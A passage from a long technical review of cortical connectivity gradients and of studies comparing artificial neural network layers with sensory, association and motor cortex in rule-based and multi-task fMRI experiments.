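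Adding two auditory regions to the toy brain shows how this can happen. Suppose the auditory regions correlate at 0.5 with motor regions, and visual regions correlate at 0.2 with both. Association regions correlate at 0.1 with motor and auditory regions and at 0 with visual ones. The association axis again comes first, with an eigenvalue of 1.9. On the next axis, with an eigenvalue of 1.6, visual regions are at −0.58, association regions at 0, and motor and auditory regions both at 0.29. Auditory and motor regions share a position because their signals fluctuate together. The calculation does not use the route a signal takes from ear to hand.

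The middle of gradient 2 is ambiguous too. In the six-region brain, association regions stay at 0 on the visual–motor axis as long as they correlate equally with both ends, even if both correlations are zero. A parcel in the middle may pass signals from vision to movement, or it may have little to do with either.

Margulies and colleagues describe gradient 2 as a contrast between the senses. They were testing the neurologist Marsel Mesulam's proposal that separate streams from the senses converge step by step on shared association areas. If gradient 1 traces that convergence, they reasoned, the next axis should separate the streams. They found that gradient 2 does so, and that it separates regions only at the low end of gradient 1.

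For a task with pictures as input and finger presses as output, gradient 2 still puts the first and last cortical areas at opposite ends, so it is a workable approximation of the processing order. A good test would be to present the same task in spoken words. Processing would then start in auditory cortex, near the motor end of the gradient, but the gradient would stay the same because it is computed at rest. If the network's layers follow the order of processing, the earliest ones should match auditory cortex.

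The mix of senses in a region also depends on what a person is doing. *A function-based mapping of sensory integration along the cortical hierarchy* (Wei, Benn and colleagues, 2024) modeled the signal at each point of the cortex as a weighted sum of signals from the primary visual, somatosensory and auditory areas. The share of variance they explained fell steadily along gradient 1 (r = −0.84) and was almost the same during films as at rest (r = 0.95). The balance among the three senses was much less stable between the two conditions (r = 0.48). During films, part of the superior temporal gyrus, which lies next to primary auditory cortex, shifted from the somatosensory toward the auditory signal. The grouping of hearing with touch and movement may therefore be partly specific to rest.

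A different method can also produce a different second axis. Zhang, Abiose and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity is Organized as Three Interdependent Gradients*, compared the connectivity maps of 109 regions and arranged them with multidimensional scaling, which positions the maps in space so as to preserve the similarities between them. Three dimensions accounted for 98% of the variance in 280 people, and a second sample of 270 gave similar results. Their first dimension resembles gradient 1. Their second has sensory cortex and the default-mode network at one end and networks for attention and control at the other, so it does not run from vision to movement. The maps formed a roughly circular arrangement with no preferred rotation, much like the tie in the toy brain when r = s, so on this account the choice of which directions to call gradients is partly a matter of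 convention.

### What correlation leaves open

Correlation is symmetric, so no calculation from a correlation matrix can show whether visual cortex sends signals to motor cortex or the other way round. The sign of each gradient is also arbitrary, because if v satisfies Pv = λv, so does −v. Software may therefore put vision at the positive end of gradient 2 in one dataset and at the negative end in another. Researchers who want a sensory-to-motor order have to use anatomy and physiology to decide that it starts at the visual end.

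*Geometric constraints on human brain function* cautions that these "gradients" record how similar connectivity profiles are from place to place. They need not reflect how much of some quantity, such as abstraction, each region has.

The threshold also affects the gradients. In the original six-region brain, comparing complete profiles gives a cosine of 0.98 for the two visual regions, 0.60 for a visual and a motor region, and 0.24 for a visual and an association region, and gradient 1 is still the association axis. Keeping only the two strongest entries in each row, the region's correlations with itself and with its partner, reduces the similarity between regions in different pairs to zero. The two main axes are then tied because the profiles no longer show which pairs are closer to each other. A 10% threshold on 91,282 points is far less drastic because each point keeps more than 9,000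 entries.

Watson and Andrews (2023), in *Connectopic mapping techniques do not reflect functional gradients in the brain*, compared two published procedures on scans of 15 people watching the film *Forrest Gump*. The first followed Margulies and colleagues, using thresholded profiles and a similarity value for every pair of points, and reproduced gradients 1 and 2. The second used complete profiles but linked each point only to those with the most similar profiles. Its axes ran straight from front to back and from top to bottom, which Watson and Andrews considered biologically implausible. Even the first procedure was sensitive to how similarity between profiles was measured. Later researchers have varied that measure. *Somatotopic functional connectivity gradients in the monkey and human striatum*, for example, keeps the 10% threshold but compares profiles by a normalized angle instead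 of the cosine.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can produce orderly axes from data that contain little order. The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn demonstrated in 2023 that PCA finds oscillations in data that are merely smooth over time or space, a result Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. The components look like waves because waves are an efficient way to describe anything smooth, so very different datasets can yield nearly the same components.

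An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives a simple case. Suppose every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and is shifted in time by a small amount τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

The slope z′ is positive while the bell-shaped signal rises and negative while it falls, so PCA returns a second, wave-shaped component even though all the neurons carry the same signal at slightly different times.

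In the spatial version, five regions sit in a row, and the walker jumps to either neighbor with the same small probability and otherwise stays put. The regions are not grouped into systems or networks. The leading axis has values of 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59 and −0.95, which decrease from one end to the other. The next has 0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31 and 0.81, which are positive at the ends and negative between them. Along the path from visual to motor cortex, the visual–motor axis has the first shape and the association axis has the second, although in this model the end-to-end axis comes first.

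To test whether processing alone could create gradients, Watson and Andrews replaced each person's scans with random noise of the same mean and variance. They then smoothed some of the noise, as researchers routinely do with real scans, and converted some of it to a standard brain template. Both steps average nearby values, which makes neighboring points more alike. Within single regions, the noise produced realistic gradients. In primary visual cortex, its maps resembled the area's real layout, from the center to the edge of the visual field, but only if the noise had been smoothed or converted. In the hippocampus and the striatum, two structures beneath the cortex, noise also produced gradients that resembled published ones.

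Gradients 1 and 2 held up better. When Watson and Andrews ran smoothed noise through the procedure of Margulies and colleagues, it produced some gradient-like patterns across the whole brain, but these did not match the real gradients well. Smoothing during processing is therefore unlikely to explain the two gradients. But the noise had no spatial structure before smoothing, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of smoothness in the cortex itself, where neighboring points share connections and blood supply. A harder test would use noise whose correlations fall off with distance as they do in real cortical signals.

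### Reliable gradients can still be artifacts

Defenders of gradients have pointed to their stability. *Two long-axis dimensions of hippocampal-cortical integration support memory function* reports that gradients in the hippocampus changed little across levels of smoothing and that random data produced no meaningful gradients. These results contradict Watson and Andrews's hippocampal findings but do not address gradients across the whole cortex.

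Knodt, Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability and predictive utility of a macroscale principal functional connectivity gradient*, measured gradient 1 twice, a few months apart, in 32 young adults in the United States and 19 middle-aged people in New Zealand. A region's position on the gradient was more reproducible than the strength of individual connections. Using longer scans and adding scans recorded during tasks both made the position more reproducible. The researchers did not assess gradient 2.

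A gradient must be stable across a person's scans to serve as a reference, but this reliability doesn't rule out artifacts. An artifact that depends on the shape of a brain region will appear in every scan. In the hippocampus, the gradients that Watson and Andrews obtained from pure noise were also highly consistent from person to person.

### Comparing a match with rotated maps

Smoothness causes a further problem when researchers compare a gradient with another map of the cortex, such as a map of which network layer each parcel resembles most. Neighboring parcels tend to have similar values on both maps, so 360 parcels provide far fewer than 360 independent observations.

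If two maps each follow one cycle of a sine wave around a ring of 360 parcels, their correlation is cos θ, where θ is the angle between their peaks. When the peaks fall at random, the correlation is above 0.7 or below −0.7 about half the time. A standard test that treats the parcels as independent would put the probability of a correlation that strong at less than one in a billion.

Surrogate maps avoid this mistake. They are artificial maps with the same smoothness as the real one but no relation to the map under comparison. In a spin test, researchers inflate each hemisphere into a sphere, rotate one of the two maps randomly and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how strongly two equally smooth maps correlate by chance. The p-value is the share of rotations that produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. In the ring example, a correlation of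 0.7 would have a p-value of about 0.5.

Watson and Andrews used 1,000 rotations per hemisphere to compare gradients from real data with gradients from noise. Some moderate correlations did not pass this test. The rotation is slightly imperfect because part of each sphere corresponds to the medial wall, where the hemispheres join and there is no cortex. They left out the points that landed there. To test a match between layers and ten groups of parcels, researchers could rotate the gradient in the same way, form ten new groups from each rotated version, and repeat the comparison. If the real gradient matched the layers better than the rotated versions did, that would show only that the alignment is closer than smoothness alone would produce.

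### Other ways to order the cortex

Knodt and colleagues list several physical properties that also change with distance from the senses, including a decrease in myelin and an increase in intrinsic timescales (how long a region retains information). Researchers can measure both without resting-state correlations, so they offer a partial check on gradient 1. They are less useful for checking gradient 2. For example, primary visual cortex and primary motor cortex are both rich in myelin, so the start and end of the path from eye to hand have similar values on a myelin map.

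Ready-made maps of cell structure and tissue properties are also available, as *Brain maps of general cognitive function* describes. But the cell structure map comes from one person's brain, while the tissue map averages data from 50 people.

Anatomists have long sorted the cortex into six types by how distinct its layers of cells are, from sharply layered primary sensory areas to barely layered areas next to the hippocampus. *The architecture of the human default mode network* (Paquola, Garber and colleagues, 2025) found that the default-mode network contains five of the six types, so it spans most of this range even though Gradient 1 places it at one extreme. The network had significantly more of a type that anatomists associate with combining several senses than 10,000 rotated versions of it did. Its areas also differed in how efficiently they communicate with the rest of the cortex, including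 areas that process sensory input.

Paquola and colleagues also found that cell structure inside the network alternated over short distances in some places, especially in prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists disagree about whether association cortex has a hierarchy or consists of parallel circuits. Because most parcels lie in association cortex, this dispute applies to much of any ranking that puts the parcels in a single line.

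Unlike correlations, tracer studies in animals show which way a connection runs. A tracer can travel back along nerve fibers and label the cells that send signals to the injection site. Anatomists classify the connection as feedforward if most of the labeled cells lie in the upper layers of the cortex, and as feedback if most lie in the lower layers. Felleman and Van Essen's diagram relies on this criterion, but Claus Hilgetag and colleagues showed in 1996 that it doesn't determine a single order. For example, if we know only that area A lies below areas B, C and D, and that these three lie below area E, then B, C and D can come in any of six orders, and with dozens of areas there are many more possible orders.

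Ordering areas by how densely they connect gives yet another order. Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2023), in *A hierarchy index for networks in the brain*, searched for the arrangement of macaque brain areas into levels that puts the most connections between neighboring levels. There are too many possible arrangements to check them all, so their program improved an initial one step by step, and 1,000 runs gave very similar results. The resulting order had 16 levels. It ran from prefrontal cortex through the parietal lobe, deeper structures, the visual areas at the back of the brain and the temporal lobe, then back to prefrontal cortex. The order is loose, because shortcuts keep every pair of areas within eight connections of each other.

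In humans, researchers can estimate the direction of signal flow from scans, for example by testing whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. The available methods disagree, so Oh, Ann and colleagues combined several of them in *In vivo cartography of state-dependent signal flow hierarchy* (2025). They tuned the combination on scans of nine anesthetized macaques and tested it on ten others. Its estimates correlated with tracer measurements at 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the best single method, but still left well over half of the variation in connection strength unexplained.

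Applied to human scans, their method orders the cortex from sensory and motor areas at the bottom, through association cortex, to paralimbic areas, which receive signals from inside the body. Motor cortex is also near the bottom on gradient 1. Even with direction included, the data support this low-to-high order and do not by themselves show a path that starts with vision and ends with movement.

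The order that Oh and colleagues found also changed with what people were experiencing. The differences in level between regions became smaller while people watched a film and larger when the researchers caused lasting pain with capsaicin, which makes chili peppers hot. Ito and Murray's participants were performing tasks, so an order measured at rest may not fit their brain activity exactly.

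## Do layers and cortical systems make the same rules abstract in the same order?

Ito and colleagues compared the network's layers with the cortex at only three steps, ordered from sensory to association to motor. For each kind of rule, they looked for the step that coded it most abstractly, first in people and then in the network.

### Twelve rules in 64 combinations

The task had four logic rules (BOTH, NOT BOTH, EITHER and NEITHER), four sensory rules (RED, VERTICAL, HIGH PITCH and CONSTANT) and four motor rules, which named the index or middle finger of either hand. Each trial had two stimuli, and each stimulus paired a bar (red or blue, vertical or horizontal) with a tone (high or low, constant or beeping). If the rules were BOTH, RED and LEFT MIDDLE, the participant had to press with the left middle finger when both bars were red and with the left index finger otherwise. The motor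 rule therefore determined the hand before any stimulus appeared, but the finger depended on the stimuli.

Before the scan, participants practiced four of the 64 contexts for 30 minutes. The four contexts had no rules in common, so together they covered all 12. In the scanner, the 96 participants were correct on 87.7% of trials in the practiced contexts and 84.2% in the new ones. Guessing among the four buttons would give 25%. Accuracy was slightly higher in new contexts that shared two rules with a practiced context (84.9%) than in those that shared one (83.5%). People could evidently recombine familiar rules almost immediately, with only a small loss of accuracy.

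### Where people coded each rule abstractly

Ito and colleagues calculated a parallelism score for each kind of rule in each of the 360 parcels. The score measures how consistently a rule switch changes the activity pattern across contexts. The table gives the average over the parcels that scored significantly above chance, after correcting for the number of parcels tested.

| Kind of rule | Mean score in significant parcels | Main location |
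|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 0.15 | higher visual areas and the dorsal attention network |
| Logic | 0.22 | frontoparietal areas, with a wider spread than the other two |
| Motor | 0.29 | somatomotor cortex |

The average scores across each system's parcels were highest in the sensory system for sensory rules, in the association system for logic rules and in the motor system for motor rules. Overall differences in signal quality can't easily explain this pattern, because all three sets of scores come from the same scans, and a system with unusually clean signals should have scored highest for every kind of rule.

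The sensory result is more complicated than the system averages suggest. The paper's abstract places the abstract coding of sensory rules in "early sensory areas", but the results section places it in higher visual areas and the dorsal attention network, which helps people select what to look at. The highest scores were in the dorsal attention network, and the three-way grouping counts attention networks as association cortex. Because the association system is so large, it can contain the highest-scoring parcels and still have a lower average than the sensory system. For example, if 20 of the 246 association parcels scored 0.15 and the rest scored 0.02, the association average would be about 0.03. If 30 of the 75 sensory parcels scored 0.12 and the rest scored 0.02, the sensory average would be 0.06.

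A high score also does not show that a region distinguishes all four sensory rules or all four motor rules. Two of the sensory rules concern bars and two concern tones, so four of the six possible pairs contrast a visual rule with an auditory one. A region that coded only whether to look or to listen would have parallel changes for those four pairs. The other two pairs would produce only noise, with an expected cosine of 0, so the region would score 4/6, or about 0.67. The same applies to the motor rules, because four of their six pairs contrast the left hand with the right. A motor region that prepared the correct hand but had no information about the finger could therefore score well above the 0.29 in the table. Ito and colleagues plotted the pairs separately in their supplement, but they do not discuss in the text the difference between coding a rule and coding the hand or sense it involves.

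Noise also lowers the score more where a rule affects the signal only slightly, so the cortical pattern may partly reflect where each kind of rule affects the signal most.

### Teaching a network the rules

Participants already knew what "red" and "left" meant, so Ito and colleagues designed two kinds of pretraining to give the network similar knowledge before testing it on the full task. For exercises that did not require a finger press, they added two temporary output units, "true" and "false", to the four that stand for fingers.

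The first kind, primitives pretraining, teaches one rule at a time. For a motor rule, the network learns to activate the finger that the rule names. For a sensory rule, it receives one stimulus feature and reports whether the feature fits the rule. For a logic rule, it receives two values of the same feature. Under BOTH, it must answer "true" if they are the same. Under EITHER it must always answer "true", and under NEITHER always "false". These exercises teach the network to treat the logic rules differently, but the correct answers can differ from those in the full task. For example, two blue bars count as "true" for BOTH in the exercise, but as false in the full task when the sensory rule is RED.

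The second kind, simple task pretraining, combines two rules. In one exercise, the network gets a sensory rule, a motor rule and one stimulus feature. If the rules are RED and LEFT MIDDLE, it should activate the left middle finger for red and the left index finger for anything else. In the other exercise, it gets a logic rule, a sensory rule and two features, and answers "true" or "false". No exercise combines a logic rule with a motor rule.

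After pretraining, the researchers removed the "true" and "false" units and tested the network on all 64 contexts of the full task without training it any further. Its accuracy on this zero-shot test depended strongly on the pretraining:

| Pretraining | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Single rules | 32% |
| Rule pairs | 71% |
| Single rules, then rule pairs | 92% |

The order mattered too. Networks that learned the rule pairs first and the single rules second performed at chance.

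Ito and colleagues attribute the success of pretraining to abstract coding. All three kinds of pretraining raised the parallelism score above that of networks without pretraining, and the score and zero-shot accuracy rose together during combined pretraining (r = 0.88). But two quantities that both increase during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Combined pretraining also improved accuracy from 71% to 92% compared with rule pairs alone, without a significant increase in parallelism, so something other than the average parallelism score must account for those 21 percentage points. More generally, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) write in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* that it remains unclear when representations with separable components are enough for a network to handle new combinations.

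In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on four contexts, as they had trained the participants, and tested them on the other 60. Networks without pretraining scored 29%, those pretrained on single rules scored 58%, and those pretrained on rule pairs scored 87%, close to the participants' 84%. This is the paper's best evidence that the networks behave like people, but these networks had two hidden layers and were trained differently from the network that the researchers compared with the brain.

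### Three layers for three systems

Ito and colleagues chose combined pretraining for the comparison with the cortex because it had given the best zero-shot accuracy. They used the version with three hidden layers and measured those layers without first training the network on the full task.

| | Sensory rules | Logic rules | Motor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical system with the highest score | sensory | association | motor |
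| Hidden layer with the highest score | first | second | second and third |

The two orders agree, except that the network's motor score already reaches its peak in the second layer, which the researchers paired with association cortex. In the cortex, the motor system alone had the highest score.

The researchers chose in advance which layer to pair with which cortical system. Nothing in the network's activity identifies the second layer as its "association" layer, and a network with two or five hidden layers would need a different pairing. If the order depends on how the task unfolds from input to output, it should also appear in deeper networks, with sensory rules peaking before logic rules and logic rules before motor rules. Ito and colleagues report the layer-by-layer comparison only for three layers and only for combined pretraining. It would be especially useful to repeat it in a network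 that learned the full task directly, because finding the same order would show that it does not depend on the pretraining exercises the researchers designed. Pretraining is not necessary for generalization, since the two-layer network trained on 60 contexts without it got 96% right on the remaining four.

In a supplementary analysis, the researchers dropped the three-way grouping of brain systems and plotted each parcel's scores against its position on a resting-state gradient from sensory to motor cortex. Sensory rules scored highest toward the sensory end, logic rules across association cortex, and motor rules in motor cortex. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries between systems. But the analysis reuses the same scores from the same people, so it is not a replication, and there are still only three points for the network.

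The paper reports no statistical test of whether the order of systems matches the order of layers. Shuffling the rule labels shows that particular parcels code a rule abstractly, but not that one system does so more than another or that the two orders agree. The researchers' submission checklist lists the figures with error bars, and the figure comparing layers with systems is not among them. They could test the cortical order by calculating, for each of the 96 people, whether sensory rules score higher in sensory than in association cortex, and likewise for the other rules. They could also retrain the network from many random starting points and count how often the same order appears.

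The size of the differences is also hard to judge, because the main comparison shows normalized scores. For each kind of rule, Ito and colleagues divided every parcel's score by the highest parcel score. This doesn't change which system comes first, and it puts all three kinds of rule on the same scale. But scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02 would look the same as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, although the first set might be indistinguishable from noise.

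### How much of the order follows from the task?

Both the network and the participants had to end with a finger press, and this alone favors abstract coding of motor rules near the output. The correct responses in the full task show why. With BOTH and RED, both bars are red on a quarter of trials, so a participant under LEFT MIDDLE should press with the left middle finger on those trials and with the left index finger on the rest. With EITHER, the proportions are reversed. Each set of numbers in the table gives the proportions of correct presses with the left middle, left index, right middle and right index fingers.

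| Motor rule | With BOTH | With EITHER |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT MIDDLE | (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) |
| RIGHT MIDDLE | (0, 0, 0.25, 0.75) | (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25) |

Switching from LEFT MIDDLE to RIGHT MIDDLE changes the average response by (−0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.75) under the BOTH rule and by (−0.75, −0.25, 0.75, 0.25) under EITHER. The cosine between these changes is 0.6. NEITHER has the same proportions as BOTH, and NOT BOTH has the same proportions as EITHER. Over all 16 combinations of logic and sensory rules, the average cosine is 0.79 for a switch between hands and −0.07 for a switch between fingers of the same hand. Four of the six pairs of motor rules involve a switch between hands, so the overall parallelism score for motor rules is 0.50.

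The same responses give a very different result for logic rules. Switching from BOTH to EITHER shifts presses from the left index to the left middle finger under LEFT MIDDLE, in the opposite direction under LEFT INDEX, and between fingers of the right hand under the two right-hand rules. The average cosine is −0.07. Switching the sensory rule from RED to VERTICAL does not change the average response, because vertical bars are as common as red ones. A layer whose activity resembled the correct responses would therefore code motor rules fairly abstractly, but logic and sensory rules with little or no abstraction.

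This does not force the network's last hidden layer to have the same scores, since the layer has 128 units and can carry information that does not affect the four output units. And the researchers measured the scores with three rules turned on and every stimulus input set to zero, a condition in which the full task has no correct response. But the motor exercise in pretraining used almost the same condition. The network received a motor rule and no stimulus, and learned to activate the finger specified by the rule. The sensory and logic exercises always included a stimulus, so only the motor rule had ever determined an answer on its own.

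The exercises also make the network more likely to code logic rules later than sensory ones. When the network answered "true" or "false", switching from BOTH to EITHER made "true" more common under every sensory rule. Switching the sensory rule changed which stimulus features mattered but not how often each answer was correct. Ito and colleagues removed the "true" and "false" units before measuring the layers, but the hidden layers had already been trained to produce those answers. Sensory rules are therefore the most likely of the three rule types to peak early, even in a network that has nothing else in common with the brain.

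The training tasks do not fully determine the order. All 12 rule units connect directly to the first hidden layer, so the designers did not build in an order by feeding sensory rules to an early layer and motor rules to a late one. The logic score rises from the first hidden layer to the second and then falls, so the network apparently makes its code for the logic rule more consistent before turning it into a response. A plausible explanation is that the first layer uses the sensory rule to pick out the relevant stimulus features, and the second uses the logic rule to combine the results. Researchers could test this by removing the part of each layer's activity that reflects one kind of rule and seeing which errors the network makes.

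### Different inputs and different timing

Ito and colleagues used brain patterns from the instruction period, when participants knew the rules but had not yet received a stimulus. Setting the network's stimulus inputs to zero likewise gives it the rules without a stimulus. But participants had to read the rules from a screen, whereas the network receives them already encoded.

Visual areas respond to the shapes of the words, but a person must understand the instruction before preparing for red bars instead of tones. A signal in visual cortex that reflects this preparation therefore probably comes back from later areas. In the network, no signal can return to the first layer, so its high sensory score arises before any later layer processes the input. The sensory score could thus peak first in both orders for opposite reasons, because of feedback in the brain and initial processing in the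 network.

The BOLD signal is slow, so the response to the instructions is still unfolding when the trials begin. The first trial began between 1.6 and 6.3 seconds after the instructions disappeared. To estimate the patterns, Ito and colleagues fitted a model with 128 task components, one for each instruction period, and describe no components for the trials. Some activity from the trials may therefore end up in the instruction patterns. The motor rule determines which hand the person uses in all three trials of a block, so this leakage would raise the motor score in the region where that score was highest. A model with separate components for the trials would show how much of the motor result comes from preparing to move and how much from moving.

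The noise that Ito and colleagues added to the network's inputs has no direct counterpart in the scans either. It passes through every layer, and the network may have learned to suppress some of it during training. A later layer could therefore score higher only because it has filtered out more noise. In the scans, much of the noise arises separately in each region's measurement. Repeating the network analysis with several noise levels, and with noise added to each layer independently, would show whether the peaks stay in the same layers.

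Even with these weaknesses, the cortical finding is substantial on its own. Across 64 contexts, parts of the cortex code each kind of rule consistently, and those parts differ between kinds of rule. The network shows that a simple feedforward system can develop a similar arrangement through training, without a designer assigning each kind of rule to a layer. Neither result establishes that the network's second layer computes what association cortex computes. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single task and examined rules but not other things a brain might code abstractly, such as stimuli or rewards. They also point out that their pretraining requires someone to know the task's structure beforehand, and they call for comparisons with other training methods.

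### Later studies of rules across the brain

Studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on parts of this result, but none of those below repeats the comparison of three kinds of rule across three layers and three cortical systems. A language study gives some support to the finding about association cortex. In *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network*, people learned rules for building new word meanings, and the researchers found abstract representations of those rules in a lateral frontoparietal network, broadly where Ito and colleagues found the logic rules. Two quite different kinds of rule therefore seem to involve similar parts of association cortex.

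Keglovits, Zielinski and colleagues, in *Task context is broadly encoded in the human brain* (2026), found a less orderly arrangement. Their participants performed one task in which a higher-level context determined how the other information applied, and a control task without such a hierarchy. The context affected activity patterns in every large-scale cortical network, more widely than any other feature of the task. A smaller set of regions, mainly in control and attention networks and the visual system, combined the context with other features. Keglovits and colleagues conclude that the brain broadcasts context widely so that any region can use it. This does not contradict the three peaks that Ito and colleagues found, because a region can carry information about context without coding it abstractly. But it does count against the idea that one stage processes a rule and then passes it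 on.

Liang, Klein-Flugge and Summerfield (2025), in *Neural Mechanism of Compositional Generalization*, trained people to use spatial rules to predict where a treasure lay from the features of a picture. The shape might give the horizontal position and the color the vertical one. In the 41 people who correctly worked out new combinations, activity patterns in V1, the earliest visual area, resembled the map of treasure locations. A simple order from input to output would put the features in V1 and the computed locations later. Attention or eye movements toward the expected location might explain the pattern, but then V1 would again be reflecting a result computed in other regions. The hippocampus, which lies outside the order that Ito and colleagues used, coded the two rules in parallel.

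Practice may also change how abstractly the brain represents rules. A 2025 paper by Ravi Mill and Michael Cole reports that the brain shifts from compositional to conjunctive representations as people learn a task. Compositional representations keep the rules separate, so they can be reused in different combinations, while conjunctive ones are specific to a particular combination. Mill's accompanying code, *CPRO2_learning_release*, tracks both kinds from block to block in a newer version of Ito and colleagues' task. A map of abstraction from people who are new to most of the 64 contexts may therefore look different after long practice. The network's layers would have to change in the same way for the match to persist.

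In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, monkeys switched among three related tasks. Their prefrontal cortex represented a stimulus's color before the response. Different tasks reused the same directions of neural activity for sensory information, which the brain transformed into a motor code that tasks also shared. The tasks could share these parts because the animals engaged only the sensory and motor codes that the current task required.

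Two of the original researchers have since examined the timing of these steps in artificial networks. In *Task Representational Dynamics for Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks* (2026), Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito trained recurrent networks, which can carry information forward in time, on the same 64-context task and varied the size of the starting weights. Small weights led to rich training, which reshapes the hidden activity, while large weights led to lazy training, which leaves that activity mostly unchanged and relies on the output connections. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 38% to 90% depending on the starting weights, and the networks with small weights did best.

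In those networks, activity distinguished many stimulus features when a stimulus arrived, while information about the context occupied few dimensions. Information about the response increased after the first stimulus, when it is sometimes already possible to answer. Under EITHER and RED, for instance, one red bar is enough. The same units can thus handle stimuli at one moment and responses at another, so the order from sensory to motor information need not match the order of the layers. The study shows that the starting weights can determine whether these representations develop at all, though it does not compare the networks with brain scans. Ito and colleagues used a single rule for setting those weights in their feedforward comparison, so their results don't show whether lazily trained layers would have the same three peaks.

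## Does dimensionality change along the layers as it does along the cortex?

Ito and colleagues compared three layers with three cortical systems, using a single task. Ito and Murray had 26 tasks and networks with ten hidden layers, so they could look for a finer correspondence. They estimated dimensionality, the number of independent directions over which the patterns for all conditions spread, whereas the earlier comparison measured how consistently each stage codes a rule.

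### Twenty-six tasks in 360 parcels

The scans come from a public dataset, the Multi-Domain Task Battery, for which 24 people did 26 tasks as varied as arithmetic, visual search and watching an animated film. Eleven of the tasks required no response. Each task ran for 30 seconds at a time, after five seconds of instructions that Ito and Murray left out of the patterns. Some tasks had several versions, so there were 45 conditions.

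For each person and parcel, the researchers tabulated the cosines between the 45 patterns from one scanning session and the 45 from another. The diagonal of each table shows how well each condition's pattern repeated, so its values need not be 1. They then compared the parcels' tables and used PCA to find the main axis along which the tables differ. This axis explained 29% of the variance, and the next explained 13%. Visual cortex is at one end of the main axis, motor cortex is at the other, and association cortex is in between. The main axis had a correlation of 0.59 with gradient 2, the resting-state axis from visual to somatomotor cortex. This correlation was stronger than chance in a test against 1,000 equally smooth surrogate maps.

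At rest, the largest contrast is between association cortex and everything else, but during tasks, what regions represent differs most between visual and motor regions. This task difference is the paper's best evidence for an input-to-output order, and it doesn't depend on any network. But it doesn't show a route from one end to the other. Visual and motor regions would differ anyway, because visual regions distinguish tasks by what is on the screen and motor regions by which fingers move.

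Dimensionality fell from the sensory to the association system and was higher again in the motor system. Along both gradient 2 and the task-based axis, a U-shaped quadratic curve fit dimensionality across parcels better than a straight line or an exponential decay, by two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The evidence is stronger for one half of the U than for the other.

| | Sensory side | Motor side |
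|---|---|---|
| Difference from association parcels | t = 7.22, p < 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 2.59, p = 0.01 |
| The same difference in standard deviations | about 0.95 | about 0.45 |
| Slope across ten groups of 36 parcels | falls from group 1 to 3 (t = −12.51, p < 0.001) | rises from group 3 to 10 (t = 2.55, p = 0.038) |

To estimate the slopes, Ito and Murray fitted two joined line segments at each of the eight possible breakpoints and kept the best fit. They then tested the slopes as if they had chosen the breakpoint, group 3, in advance, which makes both p-values too small. The fall is steep enough to remain significant after correction, but the rise (p = 0.038) may not be. The comparison between systems has a separate weakness because it doesn't account for smoothness and treats the 39 motor parcels as independent observations.

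The U shape is also weaker evidence than it looks that signals lose dimensions on their way through the brain and then regain them. Dimensionality correlated at 0.49 with gradient 1 because sensory and motor parcels both scored higher than association parcels. Association cortex lies in the middle of gradient 2, so any property that is high in sensory and motor cortex and low in association cortex will fall and then rise along that gradient. The amount of myelin does this too, although it doesn't measure the dimensionality of signals.

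### A score that falls with noise

To calculate dimensionality, Ito and Murray applied the participation ratio to the eigenvalues of each parcel's table. If the table R is symmetric, the result depends on its entries in a simple way:

dimensionality = (Σᵢ Rᵢᵢ)² / Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ²

The numerator uses only the diagonal entries, which measure how well each pattern repeats. Suppose a region has 45 completely distinct patterns. Without noise, the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 45² / 45 = 45. If noise reduces the diagonal entries to 0.2 and scatters the others around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score drops to 9² / (1.8 + 19.8) = 3.75. With diagonal entries of 0.05 and the same scatter, it drops to 0.25, even though the underlying patterns are just as distinct. Noise usually raises an ordinary participation ratio, but it lowers this one because comparing two sessions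 removes the noise that would otherwise add to the diagonal.

The real scores seem to lie in the noisy range. They run from 0.05 to 0.90 on the published brain map, but the participation ratio of a single set of patterns cannot be below 1. The scores also correlated at 0.94 with how accurately a decoder could identify the 45 conditions. That accuracy ranged from 2% to 17% across the map, and guessing would give 2.2%. Larger parcels had higher scores (r = 0.45), as the formula predicts, because the cosines of unrelated patterns vary less when each pattern has more points. Ito and Murray corrected for parcel size and still found higher dimensionality in sensory and motor cortex. But that correction cannot remove differences in signal quality, and they cite earlier findings that decoding is poor in association areas even for tasks that depend heavily on those areas.

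In one of their control analyses, they averaged the data across people before calculating dimensionality, and the fall from sensory to association cortex disappeared. They conclude that averaging blurs fine patterns that are specific to each person. But averaging also reduces noise, so the fall would also shrink if noise had been lowering the measured dimensionality of association cortex. Scanning each person for many more hours would separate the two explanations, because if noise is responsible, dimensionality in association cortex should rise toward that in sensory cortex as data accumulate.

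### A network between two parcels

To see what might produce the U, Ito and Murray took the parcels at the two extremes of gradient 2, a visual one with 81 measurement points and a motor one with 276. For each person, they trained networks to turn the visual parcel's 45 patterns into the motor parcel's. With X for the visual patterns and Y for the predicted motor patterns, the network is

H₁ = X W_in + b_in
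Hᵢ = Hᵢ₋₁ W_hid + b_hid, for i = 2 to 10
Y = H₁₀ W_out + b_out

Each of the ten hidden layers H has 500 linear units, and the same weights W_hid connect every hidden layer to the next.

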